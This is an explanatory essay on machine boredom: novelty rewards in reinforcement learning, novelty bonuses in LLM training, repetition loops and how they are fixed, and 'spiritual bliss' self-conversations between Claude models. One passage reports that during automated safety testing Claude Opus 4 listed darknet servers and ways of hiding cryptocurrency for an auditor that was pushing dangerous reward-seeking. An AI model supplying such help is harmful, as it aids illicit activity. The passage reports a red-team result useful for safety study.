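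In the methods described so far, boredom is the lack of a novelty reward. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, modeled it as a separate mechanism. They argue that an agent with curiosity alone can fixate on a few outcomes because it never stops treating them as new. Their agent therefore learns to value an outcome less once that outcome is familiar, much as an animal that has eaten its fill of a food stops working to get more.

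They compare the agent to a thrower and a catcher. The thrower chooses an action and knows roughly what it will do. The catcher has to predict the result without knowing which action the thrower chose. The gap between them is

L = KL[P(next state | action, current state) ‖ Q(next state | current state)]

where P is the thrower's prediction, Q is the catcher's, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two predictions are. Boredom is the process by which the catcher learns and L shrinks. The agent's reward is the amount by which L has just fallen, so it needs to keep finding things that the catcher can't yet predict.

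Suppose the agent has two buttons, one for a red light and one for a green light. At first the catcher assigns each color a probability of 50%, so L is 0.69. If the agent keeps pressing the red button until the catcher assigns red a probability of 99%, L falls to 0.01. The agent has then earned a total of 0.68 and can get almost nothing more from red. If it now presses the green button, L jumps to 4.6, and the agent can earn more as the catcher adjusts.

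Yu and colleagues report that agents with this kind of boredom learned to predict their surroundings better than curious agents without it. But the agents with boredom were rewarded only for making themselves more predictable and then finding something new, so the experiment doesn't show whether boredom would make an agent give up a separate goal, such as making paperclips.

Boredom helped a real robot learn a task in one experiment. In *Skill Learning by Autonomous Robotic Playing using Active Learning and Creativity* (2017), Hangl, Dunjko and colleagues taught a robot to pick up a book, which it could do only when the spine faced the right way. The robot had to learn how far to turn the book from each starting position. It was "bored" with a position when it was already sure what to do from there. It could then turn the book to a position it knew less about and practice from that one. Choosing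 its practice this way made it learn about 9% faster.

The robot got bored with easy positions but not with picking up books. It skipped the positions it could already handle and worked on the hard ones.

Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning*, added a "boredom term" to an agent that explores mazes. The agent builds an internal map and gets a reward for traveling far on it. The boredom term shrinks the distances along routes the agent has used, so repeating them earns less reward. This pushes the agent into parts of the maze it hasn't visited. Designers can then give it a task, and the map and skills it has learned help it find distant rewards.

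### Do novelty rewards help train language models?

Since 2025, researchers have been trying similar bonuses on language models. A common way to improve a model's reasoning is to have it write many answers to a math problem, check them automatically, and make the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in this training comes mainly from randomness in the model's word choices, and novelty rewards are an addition.

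The model can settle too early on one way of solving problems, after which its answers become more alike and it stops discovering better methods. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to prevent this with a bonus for answers that the model itself finds surprising:

bonus = the average of −ln p over all the words in the answer

Here p is the probability the model gave each word it wrote. The bonus is about 0.11 for an answer whose words each had a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if each had a probability of 0.5. The bonus can't exceed a set fraction of the reward for correctness, so an unusual wrong answer still gets a penalty.

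Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on four sets of math problems. Its average score was 48.2% both without a bonus and with a bonus that stayed at full strength throughout training. A bonus that faded gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on how it faded. The best result, 50.6%, came from keeping the bonus strong at first and then removing it suddenly.

In another version, several copies of part of the system estimated how well an answer would turn out, and the bonus was larger when their estimates differed. Dai and colleagues found that this bonus shrank during training without anyone reducing it, as the copies trained on more examples and their estimates converged.

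A bonus can also fade too soon. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) reports this problem, which it calls "curiosity drain", in agents that combine language with vision. The agents got a reward for prediction error, but it disappeared early in training. The solution was a mechanism that sends an agent back to familiar situations to look at them in finer detail, which gives it something new to learn.

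Other designers worry more about a bonus that is too strong. *Count Counts* (2025) describes a bonus based on visit counts and several precautions to prevent "aimless exploration". For example, on math tasks without outside tools, the model gets no bonus for writing computer code unrelated to the problem. The method also scales down the whole bonus so that it can't outweigh the reward for correct answers.

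Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, give a novelty bonus only for correct answers, because a model that can earn the bonus for any answer may learn to write "novel garbage". Even with this restriction, adding the bonus to ordinary training made the models slightly worse at math and reduced general abilities that the math training didn't reward.

Their solution is to give the taste for novelty to a different model. They train one or more "explorer" models with a novelty bonus and collect the explorers' solutions. They throw out any that are wrong, too long or stuck in a loop, and keep the shortest remaining solution to each problem. A "student" model then learns from these solutions and trains further with no bonus. In the full version, they repeat this over several rounds. The table gives average scores on five sets of math problems:

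| Model | Ordinary training | With a novelty bonus | With separate explorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6% | 45.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 29.6% | 29.2% | 34.8% |

Novelty probably explains only part of the improvement. On one set of problems, the smallest model did slightly worse than with ordinary training when it learned from unfiltered solutions, so careful selection matters a lot. Still, the student benefited from the explorers' discoveries without ever getting a reward for novelty itself.

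Punjwani and Goldblum got worse results than Dai and colleagues from adding a bonus directly, perhaps because they used a different bonus and started with models that had more prior training. But Punjwani and Goldblum also kept the bonus at a fixed strength, which gave Dai and colleagues no benefit either. When Punjwani and Goldblum trained explorers over four rounds, reducing the bonus each round worked better than keeping it constant.

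All these bonuses exist only during training. A trained language model gets no reward for novelty when it answers a question. Training may have left it with a tendency to try unusual approaches, but it has no count that rises or bonus that shrinks as it repeats a task.

### Can a reward for novelty push out the task?

The behavior closest to what the boredom objection predicts comes from agents that get no reward for the task. Burda and colleagues ran their random-network agent on Montezuma's Revenge without rewarding it for the score. One run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Scoring was never the agent's goal, but it sometimes scored well because it needed keys and other objects to reach new rooms. Once collecting them became repetitive, it had no reason to continue, so its scores didn't stay high.

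Novelty rewards can also keep an agent at a task. In their study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games without rewarding them for the score or telling them when a game had ended. Their most successful version scored better than random play in 75% of the games. In Breakout, where a player breaks bricks with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on. The agent learned to stay alive only because dying sent it back to a full wall of bricks, which it had seen many times.

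When an agent is rewarded for both score and novelty, its behavior depends on which reward is larger at the time. The random-network agent that was also rewarded for its score in Montezuma's Revenge first collected all the points it could reliably get. Then it often started interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, walking between laser gates and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations are hard to reach, so the agent had rarely seen them before and still got a novelty reward for them.

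This somewhat supports Elpidorou's worry that bored machines would do dangerous things. But the agent turned to the skulls only after it ran out of points it knew how to get, and a paperclip maximizer with iron left would not be in that position.

A novelty reward that is large enough and never fades could make an agent abandon its task completely. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each paperclip and can also press the button on the television with 100 channels, which gives it a surprise of 4.6 each time. If its designers multiply surprise by 0.1 before adding it to the reward, each press is worth 0.46 and the agent makes paperclips. If they multiply it by 0.3, each press is worth about 1.4 and the agent presses the button forever.

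The second agent stops making paperclips, as the boredom objection predicts, but it then spends all its time changing channels, which is also repetitive. It isn't a paperclip maximizer, because its designers also rewarded it for surprise and set that reward too high. If the surprise bonus fades, like the one for machines A and B, the agent goes back to making paperclips as fast as it can.

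## Why do language models get stuck repeating themselves?

A language model sometimes gets stuck in a repetition loop, producing the same words, sentences or steps until it reaches its output limit. These loops have their own causes, so they aren't simple evidence that machines don't get bored.

### How does a model choose its next word?

A language model reads the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A separate rule then picks one. After "The cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" 60%, "sofa" 30% and "roof" 10%. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token, which here is "mat". Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "sofa" 30% of the time.

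A setting called temperature adjusts how random the choice is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "mat" rises to 78%, "sofa" falls to 20% and "roof" falls to 2%. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding sounds like the best rule, since a good model should think good text is likely. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that it works very badly for open-ended writing. They gave GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the openings of web pages and had it write up to 200 more tokens, producing 5,000 passages with each rule. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times:

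| Rule for choosing tokens | Passages that got stuck |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search (compare 16 possible continuations and keep the most probable) | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that add up to 95% | 0.36% |
| Human writing, for comparison | 0.28% |

Sampling from all tokens avoids loops but often produces nonsense, because the thousands of unlikely tokens together have a sizable chance of being chosen. One passage about stranded whales included a made-up creature called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed the rule in the fourth row, which excludes the unlikely tokens.

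Holtzman and colleagues also measured how predictable the passages were. Each token of human writing was about as hard for the model to predict as the roll of a 12-sided die, while its own greedy text was easier to predict than a coin toss. They suggest that human writing is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, a program that always picks the most predictable word will not write like a person, however good its predictions are.

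### Why does one repeat lead to another?

After a language model has written the same sentence twice, a third copy usually becomes more likely. This happens even though the model can read everything it has written so far and could use that to make a third copy less likely. With greedy decoding, a model that could see only the last two words would have to loop as soon as the same two words came up again, because the same input would always produce the same output.

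Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). They trained a model on Wikipedia articles, then took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and a random-word generator. They repeated each sentence 100 times in the model's input and recorded the probability the model gave each token. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, even in the random sentences. The probabilities rose with further copies, then leveled off. They rose fastest for sentences that had a high probability before any repetition, which are the kind that greedy decoding produces.

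A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this traps a model. Suppose it has just written "I love oranges." and the chance that its next sentence is another copy depends on how many copies it has already written:

| Copies so far | Chance of another copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 or more | 99% |

If the model samples, it goes from one copy of a sentence to five only about 2.5% of the time, but once it has written five, it writes another 99 on average before it stops. Greedy decoding gets stuck more easily because it always picks the most likely next token. A 10% chance of repeating a sentence may be enough for the first repeat if the other 90% is spread over thousands of different sentences. Each copy then makes the next more likely, so the model never stops repeating it.

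*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) compares a repetition loop to a lock. If the chance of escaping the loop is close to zero at each repeat, the model will probably keep repeating itself until it reaches the limit on text length.

Boredom would have the opposite effect, because each copy would make the next one less likely. The simulated bird with a novelty reward worked that way, since it got less reward for repeating what it had just done.

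### Which parts of the model do the copying?

Language models get stuck repeating themselves partly because of a useful circuit that copies patterns from earlier in the text. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. C came after B last time, so it is a good guess for the next token.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, explains how a small model makes this guess. The model uses attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so C carries a record of B. When the model reaches the second B, another head, called an induction head, finds the token with a record of B, which is C, and makes C more likely to come next.

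Induction heads appear quite suddenly during training, and models rely on them to learn from examples in their input. They also help with ordinary writing, such as a biography that has to repeat its subject's surname even if that name did not appear in the training data.

In a repetition loop, the same circuit keeps detecting the same pattern and producing the same continuation. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that some neurons amplify the copying signal, and that induction heads can come to dominate the model's output, reducing the influence of other heads. It also describes research that found two separate mechanisms behind repetition, so induction heads may not explain every loop.

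Researchers still disagree about whether repetition comes mainly from the training text or from the network. One group trained models on text with different amounts of repetition and found that those trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more. Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) compared existing models instead. At each step, the test gave a model only the last two tokens and added its most likely next token. Starting from 96 random pairs, Pythia-160m ended up repeating a single token forever about 43% of the time. GPT-Neo-125m, which is almost as large and was trained on the same text, did so about 5% of the time.

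This suggests that the training text isn't the whole explanation. But Vera Zúñiga points out that comparing finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the training text. The test is also artificial, and the effect disappeared in four of six models when they could see the last 16 tokens.

### Do newer models still get stuck?

Loops became less of a problem as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school math contest. It counted a response as looping if the same 30-token phrase appeared at least 20 times.

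At temperature 0, every reasoning model tested got stuck on some problems. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) looped in 76% of its responses, while one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. Most of the looping disappeared at higher temperatures.

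Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a test called LoopBench out of 700 tasks chosen to cause loops, such as very long divisions and logical paradoxes. The instructions told the models to write out every step. The table shows how often some of them looped on LoopBench and on the AIME, with some randomness allowed:

| Model | AIME 2025 | LoopBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7% | 62% |
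| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 0% | 5% |

The last two, which were among the best commercial models of 2025, seldom got stuck, but LoopBench could still make them repeat themselves. Models of every kind repeated strings of digits, but it was mainly reasoning models that repeated whole statements.

How often a model loops also depends on what it is asked to write. In tests with default settings, *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* found that Qwen3-4B never looped when asked for prose but looped 21% of the time when asked for structured output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7% and 16%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, points out that loops are a practical problem for AI agents because one loop can hold up an entire task.

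### Why would a reasoning model go in circles?

Pipis and colleagues think models often loop because they haven't learned which step to take next, while repeating earlier steps is easy. Suppose a good solver takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to the beginning 30% of the time. A model trained on this solver can't distinguish the correct step from four others, so it gives each of the five a 14% chance. Going back still has a 30% chance, so it is the most likely single move. Under greedy decoding, the model goes back to the beginning, faces the same choice and goes back again.

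Researchers tested this by training a small network to navigate simple branching paths. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal only 5% of the time, although picking a branch at random would have worked 20% of the time.

Real models do something similar. OpenThinker3-1.5B was solving a problem about pairs of letters when it started endlessly restating that each word was a sorted pair. Pipis and colleagues gave its unfinished work to the larger model it had learned from, which made progress from the same point. On another problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several more times.

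Duan and colleagues also found that loops often start when a model can't make progress. The model first restates the same ideas in different words, often in sentences starting with "But" or "Wait", and then repeats itself exactly. They built a detector that uses the network's internal state to identify the first stage. Depending on the model, it caught 64% to 76% of loops, typically about 40 sentences before the exact repetition began. It also gave false alarms for 24% to 34% of normal responses.

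A person stuck on a math problem may also repeat the same steps several times, but will probably get frustrated or bored and try something else. The model, by contrast, becomes less likely to try something else as time passes, while a person becomes more likely to.

### What gets a model out of a loop?

The usual remedy is to pick tokens more randomly. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 because a lower setting may cause looping, and Qwen's documentation warns against greedy decoding for its reasoning models. Google's later Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any temperature the user sets.

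But adding randomness doesn't help a model learn what to do next. In another version of the branching-path experiment, the small network needed an average of 67 steps at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would have needed 25. Duan and colleagues found that some models kept repeating digits even at temperature 1.

Another remedy is to penalize repetition directly. Before choosing a token, the program lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The two simplest versions are

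presence penalty: new score = score − a, if the token has appeared before

frequency penalty: new score = score − b × (number of times the token has appeared)

Suppose a model in a loop gives the next token of its repeated sentence a 99% chance and gives the other 1% to tokens it hasn't used. A presence penalty of 1.5 lowers the 99% to about 96%, which makes escape at that point roughly four times as likely. A frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers the 99% to 40% once the token has been used ten times. But the model may also have used "the" ten times by then, in which case "the" gets the same penalty.

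Penalties can work well when a model loops a lot. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes tests on a coding model with most of its specialized parts removed. A presence penalty of 1.5 raised the number of problems it solved from 71 to 86 and cut loops that ran to the length limit from 44 to 25. The penalty had to cover the last 20,480 tokens because the default covered only 64, and many of the repeated blocks were longer than that.

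Strong penalties can also do harm. A related setting, the repetition penalty, scales down the scores of tokens already used, and a value of 1 turns it off. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that in 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task, raising the penalty to 1.3 made one model write increasingly broken code until it reached the length limit. A value of 1.15 did no harm on this task.

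*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective penalty called DRY. It applies only when a token would continue a passage copied from earlier in the text, and it grows with the length of the copy. DRY roughly halved the rate of loops in two large models without hurting their scores on standard tests. But *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* found that it could lower accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 percentage points. Reasoning often requires exact copying, such as carrying an equation from one line to the next.

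Companies disagree on whether to use penalties. Gemini 3.6 Flash returns an error if a user sets a presence or frequency penalty. But the recommendations for one Qwen3.6 model, which PhilippeEiffel quotes in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, include a presence penalty of 1.5 for answers without extended thinking.

Developers can also train a model not to loop. Xu and colleagues filled practice texts with copies of a single sentence and trained their model to make each copy half as likely as the one before. With greedy decoding, the share of repeated sentences in its writing fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, compared with 0.01% in human text. The model also became slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

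*Jais 3* describes a more targeted method. Its developers collected loops in their own models' output and found the token where each one began. They then trained the models to choose a different token at that point, from among the models' own plausible alternatives.

Better feedback during training can help too. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B looped in 48.1% of its responses to AIME problems after one kind of reinforcement learning, but in 26.5% when the training rewarded individual steps. These figures use a broader definition of looping that includes any response with more than 20 self-corrections.

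### Is a repetition penalty a kind of boredom?

A repetition penalty fits the definition of functional boredom because it pushes the model away from what it has been doing. A frequency penalty also grows with each repeat. Sampling at a fixed temperature isn't much like boredom, because the amount of randomness stays the same however long the loop has lasted.

But the penalty is a few lines of code that change the scores after the network has calculated them. If someone turned the penalty off, the network would go on giving the repeated sentence a high probability. So the penalty stops the repetition without the network getting bored.

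The penalties also depend on repeated words, not repeated activities. A model could make the same useless argument 50 times in different words and avoid most of the penalty. It could also get a large penalty for a table of train times that repeats station names, even though every row is useful. The Princeton students got bored when they had nothing left to learn, and counting words is a poor way to detect when that happens.

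Training against repetition comes closer, because it changes the network. The best example is another experiment by Pipis and colleagues, in which a small network learned from a solver that picked branches at random. With greedy decoding, the network kept going back to the same branches and reached the goal 44% of the time. When the solver instead favored branches it hadn't tried, the network learned to do the same. It then reached the goal every time and never went back to a branch.

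That network had developed a mild aversion to revisiting what it had already covered, which can reasonably be called functional boredom. It still pursued the goal and avoided only the unproductive branches, much as the book-handling robot came to avoid easy positions.

### Do models get tired of repeating one word?

Some models, when asked to repeat a single word forever, do so for a long time and then start writing something unrelated. This looks like boredom, which might well lead a person to do the same.

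*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation. Language models give special weight to the first token of a text, which seems to help them write fluently, so the network has to recognize which token comes first. In Llama 2, an early layer identifies it by checking, roughly, whether any different tokens come before it. A long run of one word makes this check unreliable, and the network starts to treat each repetition as the start of a new text. It then loses track of the instruction.

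In each of the four models that Yona and colleagues examined, the same few neurons responded to both the first token and the repeated words. It took between 450 and 4,000 repeats to make a model confuse the two. When they edited one model to stop those neurons from responding to later tokens, it kept repeating the word. The edit changed its scores on five standard tests by less than two percentage points.

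Boredom would not explain two of their other findings. Some words never caused the problem in Llama 2, though they are no more interesting to repeat than the words that did. Some inputs with no repetition also caused it.

The explanation is incomplete. The four models are now old, the details of the early layer were specific to Llama 2, and Yona and colleagues don't know why the models drift to the particular text they do. It also covers only models that are producing the repeated word, not models replying to a user who keeps sending the same word. But the edited model is good evidence that a malfunctioning circuit causes this drift.

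### Are loops evidence about a paperclip maximizer?

Loops in language models are some evidence against the idea that a machine would pick up boredom automatically from reading what people write. People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row, and Xu and colleagues found this in only 0.02% of the sentences in their Wikipedia text. If learning to predict human writing were enough to give a machine a human dislike of repetition, language models should hardly ever loop, whatever their settings.

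One possible reason is that training text contains few examples of a writer getting fed up after nine copies of a sentence, because someone who would be bored by that usually stops after the first. Text with nine copies may be a chorus, a form or a software error, in which case a tenth copy is quite a good prediction. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a few repetitive examples in the training text could be enough to make loops hard to escape. When they made one in every 1,000 of a small network's training examples a loop, the network's probability of continuing a loop rose towards 100% as the loop went on.

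The best models seldom loop, but it is hard to know how much of this comes from intelligence. That matters because someone who makes the boredom objection could reply that perhaps a dislike of repetition comes with intelligence. Larger models looped less in the tests by Pipis and colleagues, but Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and looping on LoopBench. Companies also choose settings that prevent loops, and some train against them.

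Loops are much weaker evidence about what a paperclip maximizer would do, because a model in a loop isn't pursuing a goal. Writing the same line of algebra 500 times brings the model no closer to the answer, while running the same machine 500 times gives a paperclip maximizer 500 more paperclips. If the maximizer did get stuck repeating one line of a plan, it would be making fewer paperclips than it could, so it would have a good reason to fix the fault.

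## What happens when a language model talks to itself?

A model in a repetition loop has usually got stuck partway through something a person asked for. In a self-conversation, two copies of the same language model exchange messages with no human and often no task. This seems like a better place to look for boredom, because the copies can talk about anything and change the subject at any time.

A program gives two copies of the model a short instruction, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want," then passes each copy's reply to the other as if a user had typed it. The program stops after a fixed number of messages. Unless the researchers add a way to leave, a copy that says goodbye will get another message and have to answer it.

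### What is spiritual bliss?

The best-known result comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and safety that its developer, Anthropic, published in May 2025. In 90% to 100% of conversations between two copies of the model, they soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. Then they thanked each other at growing length. By the 30th turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages.

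Anthropic counted the words in 200 of these conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. A single conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a pattern of behavior that conversations settle into from many different starting points. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 4 to behave this way.

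People often overstate how common the bliss was. Anthropic's card reports only that "most" conversations eventually turned to spiritual themes. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, an online post, puts the bliss at about 100% of open-ended conversations, and a later research paper puts it at over 90%. Those figures match the share of conversations that turned to consciousness, which came up before the spiritual themes.

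The bliss also depended on the copies having to keep talking. When Anthropic let them end the conversation at any time, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual part.

Opus 4 sometimes reached the bliss state even when it had a task. In automated safety tests that gave it a specific job or role, sometimes a harmful one, this happened within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In one of these, an automated auditor was trying to get it to seek rewards in dangerous ways. Opus 4 began by listing darknet servers and methods for hiding cryptocurrency, and ended with short lines of verse about a "gateless gate".

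### Did newer Claude models stop doing this?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model that April, has a larger comparison. Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations of 30 turns with each of several models, using different wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The endings changed a lot from one generation to the next:

| Claude model | A common ending | Share of conversations |
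|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Trading single emoji | 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | Trading single emoji | 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Talking in circles about being unable to end | 55% |

Bliss endings disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward, and the topics changed too. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself, and half of Mythos Preview's were mainly about uncertainty, especially about whether it has experiences.

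Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview used 37, and Opus 4.5 used 0.2.

Two copies of Mythos Preview began one conversation by asking about each other's experiences. They questioned whether their uncertainty was genuine or a performance, then wrote a sonnet about it together. Then they tried to stop. One promised to let the other's next symbol be the last word. The other thanked it for "taking on the holding", and they kept exchanging goodbyes and emoji.

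Neither Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 nor its September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 has a section on self-conversations, so these cards don't show whether the circular goodbyes continued.

### Why did other researchers find bliss in Sonnet 4.5?

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models talk to themselves, and four reached the bliss state. One was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the generation in which Anthropic says bliss disappeared. The other three were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, each from a different company. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach it.

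The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differed in several ways:

| | Test that found no bliss in Sonnet 4.5 | Test that found bliss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The model may act freely | Two AI agents should explore whatever "calls to you" and "engage authentically" |
| Conversations per model | 200 | 5 |
| Length | 30 turns | 60 messages |
| Ending in emoji or silence | Separate from bliss | Bliss, if enough gratitude or spirituality came before it |

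The definition of bliss probably matters most. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had an AI judge assign each conversation to one of six phases. The first four run from ordinary talk through reflection and philosophy to gratitude. The fifth is spiritual or meditative language, and the sixth is "symbolic compression", which includes emoji, empty space and very short messages. The researchers counted the last two phases as bliss.

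Lopez-Sola and colleagues knew that two models trading farewells might look like they had reached the sixth phase, so they counted a conversation as reaching it only if it had already spent some time in the gratitude phase or a later one. But a pair that thanked each other at length and then traded single emoji could still count as having reached bliss. Anthropic would have categorized that conversation differently, because it reserved "bliss" for things like long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji.

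One of Sonnet 4.5's conversations shows how much depends on this choice. It ended with lines such as "In peaceful silence and deep recognition" and the single word "Complete". These lines are more meditative than a thumbs-up, but they have none of Opus 4.1's capital letters and infinity symbols.

The instruction to follow whatever "calls to you" resembles the language of a meditation class, so it may also have nudged the models towards that kind of language. The extra length is a poor explanation, since the four models reached the bliss phases in the first half of the conversation. Chance is also a poor explanation, because a pattern that never appeared in 200 conversations would be very unlikely to dominate the next five if nothing else had changed.

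### Do other models have their own endings?

In early 2026, researchers compared models from several companies, telling each one only that it was a helpful assistant. They used five different invitations to talk about anything and let each conversation run for 30 turns. Many of the models ended in a recognizable way that was roughly the same for all five invitations. Pairs of Grok models drifted into excited nonsense. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to design things, producing version after version of some plan or procedure.

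GPT-5.2 did this even when it started with an unrelated subject. In one conversation about rock climbing, the copies moved from training advice to why climbing grades differ between gyms, then to scripts for explaining this to a stranger. They ended up repeating the same two short sentences about grades to each other.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 a long list of rules against frameworks, code, version numbers and decision trees, and told it to talk like a person. The copies began by discussing the feeling of being busy but not satisfied. By turn 22 they had built a branching procedure for choosing what to do in the next ten minutes.

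Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less often, though its copies sometimes traded empty messages after saying goodbye. These results may not be fully comparable with the others. A commenter who read the transcripts, wyatt_walls, noticed that the Opus 4.5 copies seemed to identify both speakers as AIs immediately, and asked whether the researchers had given them the plain "helpful assistant" instruction.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for the same effect in conversations that had a subject. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, usually with one copy in favor and one against. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar content and style had similar numbers. Then they subtracted each topic's average, so that what remained would mostly reflect how a model talked rather than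 the topic.

All the models started in about the same place and moved apart as the debates went on, each towards its own region. To measure how separate these regions were, Ko and Geiping calculated

score = D / W

where W is the average squared distance from a model's final replies to their own center, and D is the average squared distance from them to the final replies of the nearest other model. They treat a score above 1 as a sign that a model's endings are distinct, and every model scored above 1.

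This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the score can't be less than 1. D equals the first model's spread plus the second model's spread plus the squared distance between their centers. If two models each have one final reply at 0 and another at 2 on a line, their endings are identical, but W is 1 and D is 2, so both models score 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.08, but four of the eight models scored between 1.50 and 1.84.

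Other results from Ko and Geiping are more convincing. When they repeated some of the debates, the models ended in similar regions each time. The models also moved apart when neither copy had a side to defend. And the conversations differed in ways a reader could recognize. An AI judge scored Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.33 out of 1 for commenting on the conversation itself, while the next highest model scored 0.12. Nvidia's Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement, compared with 0.12 for Grok 4.1.

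So a model's habits can show up whatever the topic. But these debaters had something to argue about, and 20 turns is fairly short. The experiment shows models drifting towards their own style, which is a much milder effect than collapsing into emoji.

### Why do conversations settle into a pattern?

The simplest example needs only one model. Ko and Geiping report that in 2025, Wang and colleagues had language models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on. The texts settled into two-step cycles. For example, "The storm delayed the train" might become "The train was late because of the storm". If the model's most likely rewording of the second sentence is the first, it will keep alternating between them, even though it changes the wording every time as instructed.

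Wang and colleagues attribute this to next-word prediction reinforcing itself, which can also cause repetition loops within a single text. That can explain why self-conversations so often end in identical messages, since each copy's input is a growing record of the same exchange. It doesn't explain why Opus 4 ended up with Sanskrit and GPT-5.2 with procedures.

#### Do small biases build up?

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that each copy answers with a slightly stronger version of what it has just read. Ko and Geiping describe this as a possible mechanism for bliss. The arithmetic is like compound interest:

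warmth after n replies = starting warmth × rⁿ

If each reply is 10% warmer than the last, the conversation is about 17 times as warm after 30 replies. If each is 10% less warm, only about 4% of the original warmth is left. These numbers are invented, and nobody measures warmth this way, but they show how a bias too small to notice in one reply could dominate a long conversation. A human user would normally interrupt the process by changing the subject or telling the model to calm down.

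Models do pick up each other's manner, as this explanation requires. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model talked to itself. Some models also made their partners more flattering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 made its partners comment more on the conversation.

But not every bias grows. Ko and Geiping also asked the models after each turn how much they agreed with the statement they were discussing. When neither copy had an assigned side, each model settled at its own level of support instead of becoming steadily more extreme. Perhaps r is greater than 1 for gratitude and less than 1 for opinions about public policy. If so, we still need to know why gratitude is different.

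#### Do models forget how to be assistants?

A long conversation between two AIs is unlike most of a model's assistant training data, so perhaps the model reverts to how it behaved before that training and repeats patterns from its original training text.

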